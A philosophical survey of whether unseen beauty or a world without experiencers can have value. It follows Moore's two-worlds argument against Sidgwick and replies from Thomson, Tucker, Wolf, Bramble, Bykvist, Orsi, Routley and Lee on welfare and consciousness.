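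A landscape might be like the pen. Perhaps a valley is valuable as an end, and not just as a means to someone's pleasure, but only when somebody sees it. A defender of Sidgwick's restriction could accept this, since the restriction only rules out goods that exist "out of relation" to any consciousness. A hedonist could not, because the valley would be good as an end without being a pleasure. So on this view, hedonism would be false even though unseen beauty is worthless. Ross's conclusion that material things are valuable only as means would fail as well. Even if he was right that they are not good in a universe without minds, they could still be valuable as ends in ours.

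Korsgaard's distinction weakens Moore's argument against Sidgwick much less. If the valley is good with no one there to see it, then not all of its value depends on being seen. The test may miss values that depend on spectators, but Moore thought he had found a value that does not depend on them.

Korsgaard pointed out that the source of an end's value may lie in our own interests or attitudes. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) agree with her that some things are valuable as ends without being intrinsically valuable, but they think this argument for that view is misdirected. Suppose a valley is valuable only because people care about it. If they care about it purely for its shape and colours, its value comes from people but still varies only with the valley's own features. Considering the valley in isolation leaves out something important only if being seen, or some other relation, is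 part of what they care about.

### The Moorean reply

A defender of Moore can say that we have isolated the wrong thing. The value belongs to the fact that the pen Lincoln used still exists, not to the pen itself. Lincoln's use of the pen is external to the pen but part of that fact, so isolating the whole fact removes nothing that matters. Likewise, we should isolate the fact that someone is admiring the valley, which includes the admirer. Moore had already moved in this direction. Fletcher quotes another passage from 1922 in which Moore says that only "actual states of things" can have intrinsic value, not people or material objects.

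Fletcher finds this reply unmotivated unless we already accept Moore's strict view. It also makes some bearers of value unwieldy. Happiness is usually good, but perhaps not in a wicked person, so the valuable fact has to be that someone is happy and not wicked, and we must keep adding clauses until nothing left out could affect its value. People who say that happiness is good do not seem to mean anything so complicated.

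Regan (2003), in *How to Be a Moorean*, tests the reply on a case of rarity. A surviving Gutenberg Bible might be worth more, apart from its price, if it were the only one left. A Moorean can say that the extra value belongs to an organic unity. Perhaps people appreciate the Bible as a type, so a second copy gives a reader little new to appreciate, or perhaps the universe as a whole is better for being varied. But Regan warns that it would be cheating to call a collection an organic unity just because its value differs from the sum of its members' values. He thinks both sides have some merit and leaves the dispute open.

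If rarity does affect value, judging a thing in isolation can exaggerate its value as well as miss things, because a thing that exists alone is as rare as possible. In Hurka's example, someone might think that each whooping crane has value but that no number of them could make up for the absence of humanity. To keep the total value down, Moore would have to say, as he would for many unseen worlds, that the flock as a whole has a negative value that grows with its size. Hurka calls this hopelessly artificial and thinks it more natural to say that each crane is worth less the more cranes there are. The same could be true of unseen valleys. A valley judged in isolation might then seem well worth creating, though it would add almost nothing to a universe that already had sixty million others.

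Regan thinks a Moorean could give up the claim that value is intrinsic and keep everything else that matters in Moore's theory. We would judge what a thing is worth in a specified context instead of imagining it alone. Moore already specifies the context of his two worlds by telling us that no one is in them. Anyone who trusts his judgement about them can use it against Sidgwick without relying on the isolation test. But they cannot extend it to a valley full of admirers, because that is a different context and needs its own judgement.

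## Does anything have value if there is no one to experience it?

Someone who thinks that a world without experiencers must be worthless might believe that a thing has value only if somebody experiences it (the experience requirement), only if somebody benefits from it (the benefit requirement), or only if there is somebody who could value it (the valuer requirement). People often fail to distinguish these requirements, and Sidgwick's restriction is loose enough to cover all three.

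A thing can meet one requirement and fail another. People could admire a crystal a mile underground, but nobody experiences it. On some theories of welfare, it is good for you if your life's work succeeds after your death, though you will never know about it. An egret basking in the sun benefits from an experience, even if it cannot judge that anything is valuable.

Suppose Moore was right that the beautiful world is better than the heap of filth, and that neither world has an experiencer in it or a spectator outside it. Then the experience and benefit requirements are both false, because the worlds differ in value although nobody experiences them or gains or loses by them. This holds even if the beautiful world is neutral and the filth is bad, as long as the requirements apply to bad things as well as good ones. The valuer requirement is also false if the valuer has to live in the world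 in question. But if it requires only that somebody somewhere could value that world, Moore's example can't refute it, because anyone who considers the example could do so.

### Can anything be simply good?

One way to defend the benefit requirement is to argue that "better" means nothing here until we say better for whom, or in what way. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson attacked Moore's theory this way, concluding that "there is no such thing as goodness". In *Simply Good*, Tucker traces her argument to Peter Geach's 1956 discussion of adjectives. We can split "this is a red book" into "this is a book" and "this is red", but we can't split "this is a big flea" the same way, because the flea is big only for a flea. Geach thought "good" worked like "big", so that a good car is good only as a car. Thomson added examples such as good toasters and good tennis players.

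If they are right, Moore's comparison is incomplete rather than false. The beautiful world might be better to look at or better for painters, but no one will ever visit it or paint it. Calling it better as a world doesn't help either. Thomson argued that a kind such as "umbrella" sets standards for its members, and that it is not at all clear how "world" could do the same. Richard Kraut also rejects simple goodness in *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011). As Tucker presents this line of criticism, Moore's system needs a kind of goodness that is not relative to any person, purpose or kind of thing, and nothing has that kind of goodness.

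Tucker replies that Thomson, in her original argument, mistook Moore's concept of goodness for the property shared by everything that is good in any way. Tucker agrees that this property is hopeless. If something were good in no way, it would be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some way, and so it would be good in some way. By similar reasoning, everything would also be bad in some way. But in a later preface to *Principia Ethica*, Moore insisted that "good" has several senses and that he was interested in the one that depends only on a thing's own nature.

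Tucker accepts that goodness in this sense is not relative to anyone or anything, so Geach's point about adjectives still threatens it. He answers that some adjectives work both ways. A famous philosopher may be famous only among philosophers, but Barack Obama is simply famous. Thomson came to accept this about "famous", but she replied that we know being simply famous is being well known, whereas we don't know what being simply good is. Tucker objects that this reverses her original argument, which was that the property of being simply good doesn't exist because we can't use "good" in that way. She now says we can't use the word that way because the property doesn't exist.

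Tucker follows Moore in treating intrinsic goodness, the kind of simple goodness that matters here, as indefinable. He argues that every theory leaves some concepts undefined, and that we should judge those concepts by how useful they are. He also thinks the concept of intrinsic goodness is familiar, since we believe, for example, that the suffering a natural disaster causes is bad in itself.

This shows that Moore's question was intelligible, but it gives little support to his answer. Suffering always happens to somebody, so a critic can say that it is bad for the victims without adding that it is also simply bad. And if we judge the concept of simple goodness by how useful it is in a theory, unseen beauty adds almost nothing to the case for it, because by 1912 Moore had given up the claim that unseen beauty has value and kept the rest of his theory.

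Regan thinks critics are under an illusion if they hope to avoid something mysterious by using "good for" instead of "good". We can describe in ordinary terms what is good for a person, such as health or company, but we can do the same for whatever we think is simply good. Neither description establishes that the thing is to be aimed at, which Regan thinks is the difficult part.

Someone can also accept simple goodness and still keep the benefit requirement. On this view, it is simply good that creatures flourish, and everything else is good only because it helps them flourish. Comparing the two worlds then makes sense, and they turn out to be equal in value.

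### Goods that are not good because they benefit us

Wolf (2010), in *Good-for-nothings*, also rejects that view. One of her examples is Gerrit Dou, a seventeenth-century Dutch painter. There is more great art than anyone has time to enjoy, so if Dou had become a chemist, the people who admired his pictures would have admired others just as much. Dou himself might have been just as happy. Perhaps no one would have been worse off, but Wolf thinks his becoming a chemist would still have been a great shame.

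Wolf concedes that Dou's paintings benefit the people who look at them, just as a rescuer benefits a drowning child even if somebody else would have jumped in. Her main point is that such works benefit us because they are good, rather than the other way round. Many people enjoy *The Da Vinci Code* more than *Middlemarch*, but Wolf thinks that *Middlemarch* is more valuable and that we can't explain this by measuring enjoyment. To say why reading it is better for us, we have to mention its prose, its characters and its insight into society, which are the things that make it a good novel.

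Wolf still thinks these goods have value only if they have an audience, or at least a possible one. She thinks a great painting would not be worth saving if it were locked in a vault and would self-destruct if anyone tampered with it. She adds that if human life had ended, the loss of the Louvre would give us nothing further to regret. In a note, she says that destroying such works would not make a world worse if no one in it could ever appreciate them. She therefore rejects the benefit requirement but accepts the valuer requirement for art, and she finds Moore's view obscure and implausible.

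But Moore filled his beautiful world with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and Wolf treats nature differently from paintings. People make paintings for others to look at, whereas a mountain has no such purpose. She leaves open whether natural things have value that doesn't depend on our experience of them. So even if she is right about the vault, her example doesn't settle Moore's case.

Bramble, in *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"*, defends welfarism, the view that something is good if and only if it is good for some being or beings. He doubts that great works are as replaceable as Wolf suggests, because almost every one means more to somebody than its substitute would have. If the harpist Joanna Newsom had never taken up music, Bramble would have heard someone else on the radio and had less joy in his life. He also thinks a welfarist can call a book good because it improves a reader's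 life in some respect, even if another book would have left the reader just as well off overall.

Bramble thinks *Middlemarch* is superior because of the pleasure it offers readers who understand it. We underestimate absorbing pleasures because they are hard to notice while we are having them. Great works also give us new kinds of pleasure, and he thinks that repeating an old pleasure adds little or nothing in itself to how well a life goes. But on this account, a worthless book that gave its readers the same feelings would be just as good for them. Wolf can reasonably deny that, since she thinks being in touch with things that are valuable in themselves is part of what is good for us.

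Bramble has a better reply to Wolf's claim that art needs only a possible audience. He imagines a painting buried where people could find it but never will, and thinks it is presumably no more worth preserving than the one in the vault. Its value then seems to depend on whether anyone will actually experience it, which makes it tempting to treat the painting as a mere means to the experience. Wolf could reply that the painting itself is valuable, but only if somebody eventually sees it, and Korsgaard's distinction allows for this kind of value. Bramble admits that this is possible, but asks why a work would have to be experienced unless the value lay in the experience.

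That is a serious problem for Wolf's position between welfarism and Moore. A follower of Moore could draw the opposite conclusion, that if it makes no difference whether anyone digs the painting up, it is valuable either way. Asking whether the painting is worth preserving is also too hard a test, because the effort of preserving it could help somebody instead. In 1903 Moore thought unseen beauty was worth so little that it would rarely justify any effort. A fairer test is whether it would be even slightly better for the buried painting to survive if nobody had to give up anything for it.

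### Happy egrets with no one to value them

Thomson asked what being simply good could amount to. One answer, from fitting-attitude analyses, is that to be good is to be something it would be fitting to favour. On a simple version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, a thing is good because it is fit to be desired. Moore could not accept any such analysis, since he thought goodness indefinable, but Sidgwick's definition of good in terms of rational desire is an analysis of this kind.

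If goodness depends on favouring, worlds without anyone to do the favouring look like trouble. Bykvist (2009), in *No good fit*, argued that the analysis fails, and one of his main objections concerns such worlds. Suppose there are happy egrets but there never have been and never will be any agents. This seems to be a good state of affairs, so on the analysis it should be fitting to favour it. Orsi, in *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods*, sets out why none of the obvious kinds of favouring will do:

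1. Favouring might mean intentionally bringing the state of affairs about. Nobody could do that, because whoever did it would be an agent.
2. It might mean merely pursuing the state of affairs, or being disposed to choose it. But it can't be fitting to pursue what no one could possibly bring about.
3. It might mean taking pleasure in the fact that the state of affairs exists. We then change the example to happy egrets and no one who takes pleasure in any fact. (The egrets feel happy without being pleased that something is the case.) Anyone who took pleasure in this fact would make it false.
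4. It might mean taking pleasure in something one believes, whether or not the belief is true. We then change the example to happy egrets and no believers. Believing that this was the case would make it false, so the pleasure would be irrational.

In each case something is good though it can't be fitting to favour it in the way proposed.

Orsi replies that we can favour such a world from outside it. We can imagine the egrets and enjoy contemplating them without believing that they exist, much as we respond to events in a novel. The person contemplating the egrets does not have to belong to the same possible world as them. Orsi says the same about Jonathan Dancy's example of someone who dies alone, without friends or relatives. No one in that person's world can grieve, but it is fitting for a reader to be saddened by the story.

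Bykvist anticipated this reply and objected that the strength of a fitting response doesn't always match the value of its object. It is fitting to take more pleasure in your own child's happiness than in another child's equal happiness, and to be more upset by 100 real deaths yesterday than by 101 imaginary ones. We could correct for this by asking how we would respond behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing who we were or which world was actual. But anyone who imagines a world with no one to contemplate it knows that it isn't the actual world. Orsi answers that we can remember such facts as long as we give them no weight. The problem is in any case less pressing for Moore's comparison, because both his worlds are imaginary and equally remote from the reader.

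Unlike Moore's mountains, the egrets also have experiences. Their happiness is good for them, so the example is consistent with the experience and benefit requirements. It does count against the valuer requirement, if the valuer has to live in the same world. A hedonist such as Sidgwick would have to agree, since on his view pleasure is good whether or not anyone can judge that it is. We can therefore reject that version of the requirement without deciding whether unseen beauty has value.

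Orsi's reply needs refining before we apply it to the beautiful world. It is fitting to enjoy contemplating a beautiful landscape. If that were enough to make a thing good, the beautiful world would be good almost by definition, and Ross would be mistaken in claiming that a universe without minds contains nothing good. We need to distinguish enjoying how a landscape looks from being glad that it exists. Only the gladness bears on whether its existence is good, and Ross could say that it is not fitting to be glad that a world without minds exists. The analysis identifies what the dispute is about, but we still have to decide whether such gladness is fitting.

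### The last man

Environmental philosophers have a more famous example of value without people. *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic* (Routley, 1973) argues that human beings and their interests are not all that matters, and that some things that can't feel have intrinsic value. In the paper's best-known case, retold in The Ethics Centre's *The last man on earth*, the last human being spends his remaining time painlessly killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find. He seems to be doing something wrong, though no other human being is left to suffer for it.

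Hedonists can explain part of this reaction. Even a painless death deprives an animal of any pleasure it would have had, so a hedonist can object to killing happy animals. To test whether anything matters besides feeling, we have to suppose that the animals have already died out and the man is destroying only plants and microbes. Many people would still object, though perhaps less strongly.

People who condemn the last man may be objecting to him and not to the result. Wolf makes a similar distinction about a doctor who chooses a specialty that already has plenty of good applicants. The doctor may deserve admiration for her benevolence even if her choice leaves nobody better off. Likewise, the last man may deserve contempt for his destructiveness even if the world he leaves behind is no worse. We can remove his conduct from the case by letting him die peacefully and having a comet sterilise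 the planet afterwards. Anyone who still thinks that something bad has happened is making a judgement about the world, as Moore's readers have to do.

Even then, the judgement may have nothing to do with beauty. If it is wrong to wipe out the last orchids, it seems just as wrong to wipe out the last slime moulds, so people apparently care about these things because they are alive. They may think that water and sunlight are good for a tree, and that a tree loses something when it dies. In that case they have rejected the experience requirement but kept the benefit requirement, and nothing is good for a sunset in the way that water is good for a tree.

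To test beauty alone, we could imagine the last man on a lifeless planet, setting a charge to demolish a magnificent canyon after he dies. But anyone who is unsure about Moore's two worlds will be just as unsure about the canyon. The original last man case helps Moore only indirectly. If plants have value that no one experiences, Sidgwick can't dismiss unseen beauty merely because no one experiences it, but unseen beauty might still have no value.

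Defining value as value for human beings would not settle the question. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, point out that the word "value" already has an ordinary use, which is not confined to humans. A definition that confined it to them would build in a substantive claim that others are free to reject.

### Is consciousness what makes things matter?

Lee (2025) argues in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, meaning that it can be doing well or badly. The version he defends requires only the capacity for consciousness, so people in a dreamless sleep still count. If he is right, the last man harms no one by destroying plants.

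Lee points out that it is odd to ask whether your houseplant has a life worth living, or whether you are doing better than McDonald's. He accepts that plants can flourish and, in a sense, have interests. But so can livers, beehives and corporations, and if talk of a liver's welfare is only a metaphor, we need a reason to take talk of a plant's welfare more literally. We could limit welfare to living organisms, but that would include bacteria and exclude a conscious machine that felt pain. Lee thinks consciousness sorts these cases more neatly than any other property. This won't persuade someone who accepts that bacteria have welfare, but it shows that they need to explain what that welfare has in common with ours.

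Despite the paper's title, Lee's thesis is about welfare, not value in general. He allows that someone could accept it and still think that plants are intrinsically valuable and that it is bad to destroy them, and Moore could say the same about mountains.

Lee thinks a conscious life need not contain anything good or bad. He imagines a subject called Zero, who only ever sees grey, finds it neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and has no desires or knowledge. Lee thinks Zero has a welfare level of zero, as a photon has an electric charge of zero, whereas a rock has no welfare level at all. This distinction matters when a hedonist compares Moore's worlds, which contain no one. The worlds have equal total welfare, but they have no average welfare to compare because there is no one to divide by. Adding Zero to each would give both an average of zero without making either better or worse for anyone.

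Lee's thesis implies that Moore's worlds are equally worthless only when combined with welfarism, the view that things can be good or bad only by being good or bad for someone. If that view is true, and only conscious beings can do well or badly, then worlds without consciousness contain nothing good or bad. The argument is valid, but its welfarist premise is the benefit requirement, which Moore's judgement about the two worlds contradicts. He could accept everything Lee says about consciousness and still reject that premise.
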